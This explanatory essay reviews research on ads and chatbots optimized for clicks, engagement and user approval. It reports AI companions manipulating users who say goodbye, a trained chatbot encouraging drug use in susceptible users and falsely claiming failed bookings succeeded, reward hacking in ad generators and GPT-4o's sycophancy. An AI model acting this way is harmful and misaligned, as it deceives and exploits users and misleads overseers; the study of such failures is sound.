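Kuaishou's notifications would suit the missing experiment. A generator would write 20 draft notifications for each of several thousand videos, and these drafts would form the catalog. One reward model, trained on clicks, would score every message in the experiment, and the researchers would compare four systems.

| What the system can send | Choosing the highest score | Training by RL on the score |
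|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 drafts | Rank the drafts | Train a model to write the identifier of a draft |
| Any text | Write 20 new drafts and rank them | Train the generator itself |

The two systems in the middle column should behave almost identically, because both choose the best of 20 drafts by the same generator. If they didn't, something would be wrong with the setup. The important comparison is between the two systems trained by RL. They would share a starting generator, a set of videos and a reward, but only one could write new messages.

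The catalog should keep its false drafts, because removing them beforehand would guarantee a good result for the closed system, and the experiment would be measuring the benefit of fact-checking. If 2% of drafts contain a claim that the video doesn't support, and errors occur independently, about a third of videos will have at least one such draft among their 20. The closed system can send a false message only for those videos, however hard it optimizes, while the open system could send one for any video. Another group with a fact-checked catalog could show separately how much protection the checking adds.

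People who didn't know which system had written each message would compare it with its video and count the unsupported claims. They would need to check about 3,800 messages from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of messages with unsupported claims. The researchers would also record how similar each system's messages were to one another, since both systems could become repetitive. They would ask recipients whether the video matched the message and whether they were glad they had watched it. Paid volunteers who knew about the study would be a better audience than ordinary users, because some of the messages would probably be false.

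The systems should be compared at equal click-through rates as well as at the end of training. If both made equally many false claims for the same increase in clicks, the reward would be the main problem, and using a fixed catalog would help only by limiting how much the system could increase clicks. If the open system made more false claims at the same click-through rate, that would be direct evidence that the freedom to generate makes this objective more harmful. The open system might also get its extra clicks by describing videos more clearly, in which case recipients should be more likely to say the video was what they expected.

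## Ads generated and trained on clicks

Advertising platforms already run something like the experiment proposed for Kuaishou's notifications. They show generated ads to millions of people, record who clicks and use the results to train the next version of the generator. However, they mostly measure clicks, sales and revenue, and rarely check whether the ads are true or whether buyers are happy afterward.

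An ad also serves more parties than a post in a feed. The advertiser wants customers, the platform wants revenue, and the viewer may want neither the ad nor the product. A click is therefore a proxy for what the advertiser wants, but only sometimes for what the viewer wants.

### Ad text on Facebook

Since November 2023, Meta has offered advertisers a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations of their ad text. Advertisers can edit the suggestions, ignore them or run up to five versions of the text, and Meta's delivery system favors the versions that perform best.

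The first models behind this tool learned by imitating sample rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, that learned from clicks. Meta already had suitable data because many advertisers had tested several human-written texts for the same ad. If two versions had the same image and target audience, a difference in click-through rate (CTR) probably came from the text. Jiang and colleagues collected texts with at least 2,000 views each and formed about 7 million pairs, marking the text with the higher CTR in each pair as better.

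They trained a reward model to score texts so that

probability that text A beats text B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0, A has a 62% chance of getting the higher CTR. On pairs it hadn't seen, the reward model picked the text with the higher CTR about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is unreliable on any single pair, but even a slight advantage can add up over hundreds of thousands of ads.

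Jiang and colleagues then used RL to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on the reward model's scores, with the usual KL penalty. They also subtracted α × length from the score, because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Suppose one draft scores 1.2 and has 60 tokens (words or pieces of words), while another scores 1.0 and has 30. If α is 0.01, the length penalty lowers the scores to 0.6 and 0.7, so the shorter draft gets the higher reward if the KL penalty is the same for both.

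Reward hacking still occurred after a certain amount of training, when the reward kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues chose which saved version of the model to use based on a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgments. A second reward model can reveal errors specific to the first, but if people click on misleading ads, both models will score those ads highly.

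The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest a model trained only by imitation. CTR was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.03), or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about 0.7% to 13%. Simply dividing each group's total clicks by its total views gives an increase of 13%. The evidence that click training helped is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size of effect.

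Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, although they didn't create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But it also gave the delivery system more versions to choose from, so part of the gain may come from selection, as in best-of-n, rather than better writing. Both groups had a generator, so the test measures the benefit of click training but not the benefit of a generator over human writing alone.

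### Ad videos on TikTok

*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes video ads for TikTok. A model with 8 billion parameters first chooses a strategy for a product, such as replacing the music, adding an opening hook, reordering existing clips or generating new ones. It then writes detailed instructions for a video generator and editing software. To plan new scenes, it can look up ads that have performed well and adapt their storylines. In this respect the system fits the skeptics' account, since it starts from what has already worked.

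An ad's click-through rate (CTR) depends on where and to whom the platform shows it, which makes clicks hard to learn from. Bu and colleagues therefore reserved some traffic for a fairer comparison. Their system made 12 videos for each product and showed them to users at random, bypassing the usual ranking. Only videos with at least 1,000 views counted. The researchers paired the videos with the highest and lowest CTRs in each group, collecting a million pairs in a month to train a reward model.

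Even with equal exposure, such pairs can be misleading. Suppose all 12 videos have a true CTR of 1%. After 1,000 views each, chance alone would typically give the best one a measured CTR of about 1.5% and the worst about 0.5%, and the reward model would learn from a difference that doesn't exist. Videos with more views have less of this noise, but it may still help explain why the finished reward model picked the video with more clicks only 60.85% of the time. Bu and colleagues point to another cause, the model's lack of information about viewers' past behavior.

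Bu and colleagues also trained a second reward model on human standards of quality, partly to catch visual defects and clickbait. TikTok's advertising experts wrote the standards, and three people compared each pair of videos. The researchers kept 10,000 pairs on which all three agreed. The model matched human judgments 69.5% of the time but picked the video with more clicks only 53.3% of the time, so quality by these standards barely predicts which ad people will click on. The standards include how strongly a video grabs attention, as well as whether it is logical and consistent with the product, so a video that meets them may be a good ad without being good for the viewer.

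Training had two stages. A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) first made the model more likely to produce the winner of each pair and less likely to produce the loser. Then came RL, in which the model wrote eight outputs for the same product and became more likely to produce those that beat the group's average. For the video instructions, the reward was

0.6 × performance score + 0.4 × quality score

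after rescaling both scores. Bu and colleagues also tried training on each score alone. The table shows how often each model's videos beat those of a model trained only by imitation.

| Training | Wins on performance | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 54.18% | 49.48% |
| RL on performance | 61.04% | 51.74% |
| RL on quality | 50.78% | 60.24% |
| RL on both | 60.52% | 55.86% |

Training on performance alone did not reduce quality below its starting level. Adding the quality score raised the quality win rate by about 4 percentage points and lowered performance by only half a point. However, the reward models used to train the system were also used to score these comparisons, so if a video exploits an error in a reward model, the same error helps it win. People who had no part in labeling the training data would be better judges.

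A separate A/B test on live traffic compared the final system's performance, though not the quality of its ads, with that of the imitation-trained model. The final system raised CTR by 2.72% and the conversion rate, the share of clicks that lead to a purchase or another action the advertiser wants, by 2.63%. Together these mean about 5.4% more conversions for the same number of views. Replacing a largely manual process with the imitation-trained model had earlier raised CTR by 3.48% and the conversion rate by 2.30%, so learning from clicks improved results about as much as automating the process had. Bu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for either test.

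### Videos made for a predicted interest

Kuaishou's Recommendation-as-Generation system starts with the user, whereas AdLlama and AgenticGen start with a product and look for an ad that works on the people who see it. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each video two identifiers, one for its content, such as the topic, and one for its style, such as the rhythm and atmosphere. As in OneRec, a recommender predicts the identifiers of a video the user would like.

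Another model combines these identifiers with facts about the advertised product to write shot-by-shot instructions for a new video. Three AI agents then plan the visuals, sound and effects, and can revise the video up to twice. In one example, the system predicts the interests of a woman aged 25 to 34 who follows baby care and looks for good value, then makes a matching ad.

Predicting the identifiers takes about a tenth of a second, but making the video takes about three minutes, which is too long for someone scrolling through a feed. Kuaishou therefore stores finished videos. If the store has one with the right identifiers, the user sees it. If it has nothing with the right content, the user sees the closest match, and Kuaishou queues the missing video for production. Each video therefore fits an interest that many people may share. The system still selects each video from a catalog, but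 the recommender's predictions determine which videos are added to it.

For training, Cheng and colleagues made user feedback the goal and treated the other aims as minimum requirements:

reward = user feedback − λ₁ × shortfall in fit − λ₂ × shortfall in quality

User feedback combines actual clicks, likes and purchases with predictions from Kuaishou's ranking models. Fit is how well the video matches the predicted interest. A shortfall is zero once the video reaches the required level, and training raises λ₁ or λ₂ if videos keep falling below it. For example, a video with a feedback score of 5 that falls 0.2 short on quality gets a reward of 3 if λ₂ is 10. For the video-making agents, the required level was 1.1 standard deviations above the pre-RL average. If scores followed a bell curve, about 14% of pre-RL videos would have reached it.

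That is a demanding standard, but it covers only production quality, such as stable images, suitable music and well-matched subtitles. A polished video with a false claim could meet it. Cheng and colleagues tested the videos with outside AI models and with 20 people, who preferred the system's videos to those from a fixed production process by 52.9% to 34.4%. These judges were separate from the reward models, which makes the comparison more convincing than AgenticGen's. But the 20 people included engineers, product managers and advertisers, who may judge ads differently from the people the ads target.

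Cheng and colleagues tested the system on live ads and measured the platform's revenue.

| System | Change from older recommender | Change from generative recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Generative recommender, existing videos | +3.526% | – |
| The same with the new identifiers | +4.460% | +0.902% |
| Full system, with generated videos | +5.462% | +1.870% |

The paper attributes the whole 1.87% revenue gain to generating videos. However, the new identifiers had already raised revenue by 0.90% before the system generated anything, by improving the choice among existing videos. The remaining gain of about 0.96% also includes the effect of RL on the recommender. Generation therefore probably raised revenue by less than 1%, compared with 3.5% from switching to a better way of searching the catalog.

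This is the closest so far to a direct comparison of a well-searched catalog and a generator pursuing a similar objective, and the small gain supports the skeptics. But Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of the ads shown were generated. If only a tenth were, the effect of each generated ad could be about ten times the average gain across all ads shown.

### Generated ads against human ones

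An experiment at Alibaba separates the effect of generating an ad from the effect of training on clicks. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) used language models to write product titles for ads in an online shop. Each method wrote titles for a million products, and shoppers saw either the generated title or the human-written one.

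| How the model produced titles | Products where it beat the human title | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating a good title for a similar product | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Training on titles that won live tests | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| DPO, with the human titles as losers | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO, favoring large and repeatable wins | 60.2% | +4.76% |

Titles generated without click training did worse than human-written ones, and every method that learned from clicks did better. When Alibaba used the best method on all its traffic, click-through rate rose 1.11% over the human titles and revenue per thousand views rose 1.02%. Shoppers may have benefited too, because the generated titles were shorter and easier to read than the human ones, which Chen and colleagues describe as informative but stuffed with keywords.

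The human writers had a disadvantage, though, because the test compared one human title per product with titles from a model trained on hundreds of thousands of live results. The gap might have been smaller if people had written several titles for each product and the platform had kept the one with the most clicks. Neither AdLlama's test nor Alibaba's compared the best of several human texts with text from a generator trained on the same clicks, a comparison that would isolate the effect of generation.

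The largest field study of AI-made ad images, *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), covers a generator that was not trained on clicks. The researchers worked with Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites. In the summer of 2023, Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that made images with Stable Diffusion 2. In the campaigns studied, ads with AI-made images had a click-through rate (CTR) of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for ads with human-made images.

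That apparent gain of 17% disappears in a fairer comparison. Exner and colleagues matched "sibling" ads, created by the same advertiser on the same day for the same product and campaign. Among 4,633 such ads, AI-made images did slightly worse than human-made ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The raw averages had combined campaigns with very different click rates.

They also asked people to rate whether each image looked AI-made. Among images that looked definitely human-made, the odds of a click were about 33% higher if AI had made them. As the images looked more artificial, this advantage shrank and then reversed. Advertisers might conclude that they should hide the use of AI, and a generator trained on clicks could learn to do so without anyone intending it. But images that look natural may also be better in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that hiding the source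 attracts clicks.

PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reported the same two click rates from a Taboola announcement in January 2026 and dated the data to 2025, but the paper's data cover June to August 2023. The difference matters because today's image generators produce far more realistic images than Stable Diffusion 2 did.

In a smaller campaign, Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura used clicks to guide the choice of AI-generated backgrounds for an outdoor-activities company's Instagram ads, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign*. They used active learning, in which the results of each trial help decide what to try next. The AI-made ads averaged a CTR of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. This 50% advantage comes from one company's campaign, so it is weak evidence of how the method would do elsewhere. Like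 Alibaba's result, it also combines the effects of generating images and searching through them.

### Tailoring and persuasion

Critics of generated advertising often worry most that a generator could tailor its pitch to each person's weaknesses. There is little evidence that this works well, and *LLM-Generated Ads* is one of the few experiments to match ads to personality.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compared ads written by a language model with ads written by people, all aimed at readers high in openness or neuroticism. Readers in the openness group rated the products almost identically, at 4.14 with the model's ad and 4.13 with the human one. When readers had to choose among the ads, they picked the model's 51.14% of the time. They chose its neuroticism ad much more often than the human one (24.93% against 17.04%), but its openness ad less often. These figures suggest that a model can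 tailor an ad about as well as a person can. They don't show that tailoring makes an ad more effective, and choosing an ad in a study isn't the same as clicking on one in a feed.

Research on political persuasion provides much stronger evidence on tailoring. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants spent about nine minutes on average discussing a political issue with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. They rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

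Some chatbots received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some of the training methods also used details such as age, gender and party. This personalization added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1 point.

Optimizing the replies had a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot then generated at least 12 candidate replies and used the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-n). The table compares this method with other changes. "Accuracy" means the share of factual claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate.

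| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion, in points | Accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, possibly chance | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

With the reward model, a small open model became about as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points in commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

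The most persuasive chatbots filled their replies with factual claims, and the more claims they made, the more of them tended to be wrong. The errors don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In the Old Bailey experiments, however, false information was among the tactics most closely associated with changing a juror's mind. If errors are only a by-product in advertising too, a company could filter out false claims without losing many sales.

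Advertising differs from these conversations because few people will discuss a brand of shampoo for nine minutes, and deciding to buy something is different from agreeing with a statement. The experiments also gave chatbots only a short description of each person, not months of clicks and purchases. A generator that kept testing messages on the same person might gain more than 0.43 points from tailoring. So far, though, optimizing a message for people in general appears to matter more than tailoring it to each person.

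### How far sales keep ads honest

Feeds that maximize watch time get no direct signal when a video wastes a viewer's time, but advertisers get at least a partial signal when an ad is misleading, because people who click on it often don't buy. In an invented example, an advertiser pays $0.50 per click for three ads, each with 10,000 views.

| Ad | Clicks | Sales | Returned | Cost per sale kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
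| Honest | 200 | 8 | 0 | $12.50 |
| Promises a discount that doesn't exist | 300 | 6 | 0 | $25.00 |
| Makes a false claim about the product | 200 | 12 | 3 | $11.11 |

A system trained on clicks would choose the false discount, but the advertiser would soon notice that each sale cost twice as much. The false claim about the product is harder to catch because it brings in more sales than the honest ad, and each sale that remains after returns still costs less. Measuring sales therefore discourages deception that buyers discover before they pay, but does much less to discourage deception that they discover later or never.

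AgenticGen's results suggest that this discipline works to some extent. If all the extra clicks had come from people with no interest in buying, the conversion rate would have fallen by about 2.6%. Instead it rose by about that much, even though the training data ranked videos by CTR. In the Taboola study, too, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in conversion rates between AI-made and human-made images in campaigns aimed at purchases. But they couldn't see the pages the ads led to, so they couldn't clearly tie conversions to the images.

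Other advertisers have less reason to care what happens after the click. Only about a third of the sibling ads belonged to campaigns aimed at purchases, while about half belonged to campaigns seeking leads, meaning the contact details of possible customers. Some advertisers buy clicks to bring people to pages filled with more ads, so they can profit even from a curious visitor who buys nothing. Exner and colleagues found that these advertisers got fewer clicks with AI-made images, perhaps because they had already optimized their human-made ads. A generator trained on their own click data might do better.

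AdLlama's test didn't include sales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that click-through rate is a proxy for conversions, which they consider the true goal, and say they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Advertisers provide another check, since they must select each text before anyone sees it. This protects the advertiser's reputation more than the viewer, because an advertiser willing to exaggerate can approve exaggerated text.

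The gains in the large deployments are modest, mostly between 1% and 7% in clicks or revenue. Gains of that size are worth a lot of money on a mature platform, but they give little support to predictions of irresistible content and little indication of how large the gains could become. AdLlama learned from a single batch of past results for human-written ads, and Jiang and colleagues suggest repeatedly feeding the results of generated ads back into training. If reward hacking gets worse with further optimization, it would be hardest to detect after only one round.

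None of the papers on AdLlama, AgenticGen and Recommendation-as-Generation reports how often the ads deceived people, whether buyers regretted their purchases or whether viewers were better or worse off. A 2.63% rise in the conversion rate could come from clearer demonstrations, which help people find products they like, or from more effective pressure to buy. Comparing return rates, complaints and a survey of buyers a month later between the two groups in the same A/B test would help to distinguish these explanations.

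## AI companions and chatbots trained on user approval

An advertiser can read a generated ad before anyone else sees it, but nobody can check a chatbot's next reply that way. Some companion apps have a catalog of characters that people browse much as they browse videos, but each character's replies are new. If generating content makes a wrong objective more harmful, chatbot conversations are a good place to look for the harm.

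Three questions are easily confused: what the chatbots do, whether an engagement objective caused it, and how users fare. A chatbot can be clingy without being trained to increase engagement, and people can spend hours with one that does them no harm.

### When a user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. The apps were PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sending a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, 1,200 in all, and two people classified them.

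The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it implied that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. By this standard, 59% of PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative, as were 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

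De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of real conversations with Flourish, the older chatbot Cleverbot, and a companion built for research. If people said goodbye equally often on the five commercial apps, they would get a manipulative farewell in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so heavy users might see these replies more often.

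To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the results of both experiments.

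| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is something more to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

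The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got it sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who got the neutral reply, but they stayed only 82 seconds longer. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, this kind of hint worked as well after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

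Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why all five tactics led people to send more messages. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative farewell. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, but one person replied "weirdo..." to a companion that had grabbed them by the arm, which a system that counts messages would record as engagement.

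Complaints and cancellations may not be enough to discourage manipulation, as the last column of the table shows. Restraint and neediness made people much more inclined to quit, but the hint did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that maximized engagement while watching for angry customers would therefore have reason to keep the hint. But these ratings are for an imaginary app, and real users might behave differently after seeing the same hint every night.

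### Engagement training or role-play

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their owners generally benefit when people stay longer. This motive doesn't show what they trained their models to do. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative farewells came from optimizing the model, came from developers' instructions or were a side effect of other training.

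Role-play could explain many of them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random. A language model playing a jealous lover may object to a goodbye simply because jealous lovers in fiction do. The characters' popularity could also matter. If users prefer clingy characters, many characters on the app's popular list will be clingy, and an engagement objective could encourage manipulation just by ranking that list, without changing how the model generates replies.

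Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way. But it differs from the others in its purpose and character as well as in how it makes money, so comparing them doesn't establish why the others do.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how Chai Research, the company behind the chatbot app Chai, optimized its chatbots for engagement. The company trained a reward model on signals that the app collected automatically, such as whether a user kept talking. At each turn, the chatbot generated several candidate replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30%.

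Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five commercial apps. Its system may have changed between 2023 and the farewell study, and a reward model that favors long conversations might simply favor funnier or more imaginative replies. Still, if selecting replies for engagement were the main cause of manipulative farewells, Chai would probably have more of them. The farewell study has no comparable information on how the other companies trained their models, so it can't show whether engagement training explains the difference between, for example, Talkie and Replika.

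Researchers could separate the explanations by giving the same characters to a model before and after engagement training. If the characters were equally clingy in both versions, role-play would be the better explanation. If they became clingier after training, the objective would be at least partly responsible.

### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran experiments in which the objective was known. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the disapproved ones less likely. The updated chatbot then talked to more simulated users.

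In one scenario, the user was tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged it. In another, the user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user didn't see the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged drug use and told people that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same kinds of behavior.

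Williams and colleagues designed these simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the highest-scoring replies were harmful. It is more surprising that the training so easily overcame the model's earlier safety training.

In a more realistic version of the therapy scenario, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it to those users and behaved appropriately with the other 98%. It could tell them apart because each conversation included background on the user, which suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The targeting also occurred in versions that didn't describe them as gullible.

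An example with invented approval rates shows why such a small group can affect training.

| Reply | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Approval from other users (98%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

A chatbot that had to treat all users alike would give good advice, but one that can recognize susceptible users gains 1.2 percentage points in approval by harming them. An A/B test would show this as a small improvement. If 2% of users are susceptible, a service with 100 million users has two million of them.

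A personalized recommender could also single out these users, but only if its catalog contained something suitable to show them. A chatbot can write the encouragement itself and fit it to the problem a person has just described.

The political persuasion experiments described earlier found that tailoring a message to the individual added very little to its average effect. This is consistent with the results from Williams and colleagues, because a tactic that works on only 2% of people would barely change an average. But their experiments didn't include any real users. Real conversations may not give a chatbot such clear clues about who is susceptible, and it may need many more conversations to learn to identify those people.

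Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards, with mixed results. They first mixed examples from safety datasets into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy scenario, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

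Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. Reading its reasoning might not have helped much either, because when Williams and colleagues had the chatbot write out its thinking before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

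Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that 33% had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were a much more common choice than companion apps.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

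OpenAI trains its models with RL on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

A modest change in the weight given to user ratings can make a flattering reply outscore an honest one. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

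Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the new version based on the positive results from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

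OpenAI's explanation is better evidence about cause than the farewell study, because OpenAI knew what it had changed. But it had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. A thumbs-up also measures approval, not time spent. People may return to a chatbot that annoys them, or approve of an answer that lets them close the app.

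The A/B test failed because it measured whether users liked the model after OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked. The test therefore couldn't reveal that the model was pleasing people in ways that were bad for them. This problem applies to both measures.

However, OpenAI corrected the mistake within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* counts 500 million weekly users of the product, and obvious flattery on that scale quickly attracts attention. If the change had been subtler, or had affected only the 2% of users who responded well to it, the testers and the public would have had much less to notice.

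### Experiments on loneliness

Several experiments suggest that companions help lonely people, at least briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), another paper led by De Freitas, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based AI assistant, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The relief also appeared in a week-long study with daily conversations, and seemed to come from "feeling heard".

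Some longer studies are positive too. The same summary describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion had better emotional and general wellbeing afterward than students who weren't assigned the app. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that severely lonely students in China who talked to Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months.

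Other trials found no such benefit. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-year students to text another student they didn't know, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although its messages showed more empathy than those of the human partners.

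The university's announcement gives no effect sizes, and the comparison may have favored the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that students in a trial of this kind had met their partners briefly in person, and that it was unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

In a smaller trial of 183 people, Guingrich and Graziano compared those who used a companion chatbot for three weeks with those who did not. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025).

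These results may conflict less than they seem. The British Columbia students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in a journal, but two weeks of such conversations didn't make them less lonely. A conversation may briefly improve someone's mood without changing how connected they feel in general. The students were also surrounded by potential friends, so the result may not apply to a housebound person with few alternatives.

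Short-lived relief from loneliness could produce more engagement than a lasting cure, because a person whose loneliness returns every evening has a reason to open the app again, while one who has made friends may not. None of these trials shows that a company has optimized for short-lived relief, but a retention metric would reward it.

### Warm and cold chatbots over a month

Kirk and colleagues tested whether it matters how much a chatbot acts as if it wants a relationship with the user. They modified the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. Adding the vector made the chatbot warmer. It joked more, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed more interest in a relationship with the user. Subtracting the vector made it colder and more formal. The researchers created five versions of the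 chatbot by multiplying the vector by different numbers between −1 and 1.

The 2,028 adults in the main trial each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Difference between warm and cold versions |
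|---|---|
| How engaging people found the first conversation | About +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging people found the twentieth conversation | About +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

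By the twentieth conversation, the warm versions' advantage in engagement had shrunk by 62%, because people tired of them and got used to the cold ones. But people with a warm version still felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in AI companionship in the future. They also felt slightly better than the others straight after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month, and their emotional and social health didn't measurably improve.

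A developer who trained a chatbot on people's ratings of a single reply or session would conclude that warmth was much more appealing than people found it a month later. Tracking whether people came back might not correct the mistake, because some people kept wanting to talk to the chatbot even as they liked it less.

Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of individuals. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person will show it, or one more for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discusses personal matters. The classification depends only on whether a person's ratings rose or fell over four weeks, so it isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

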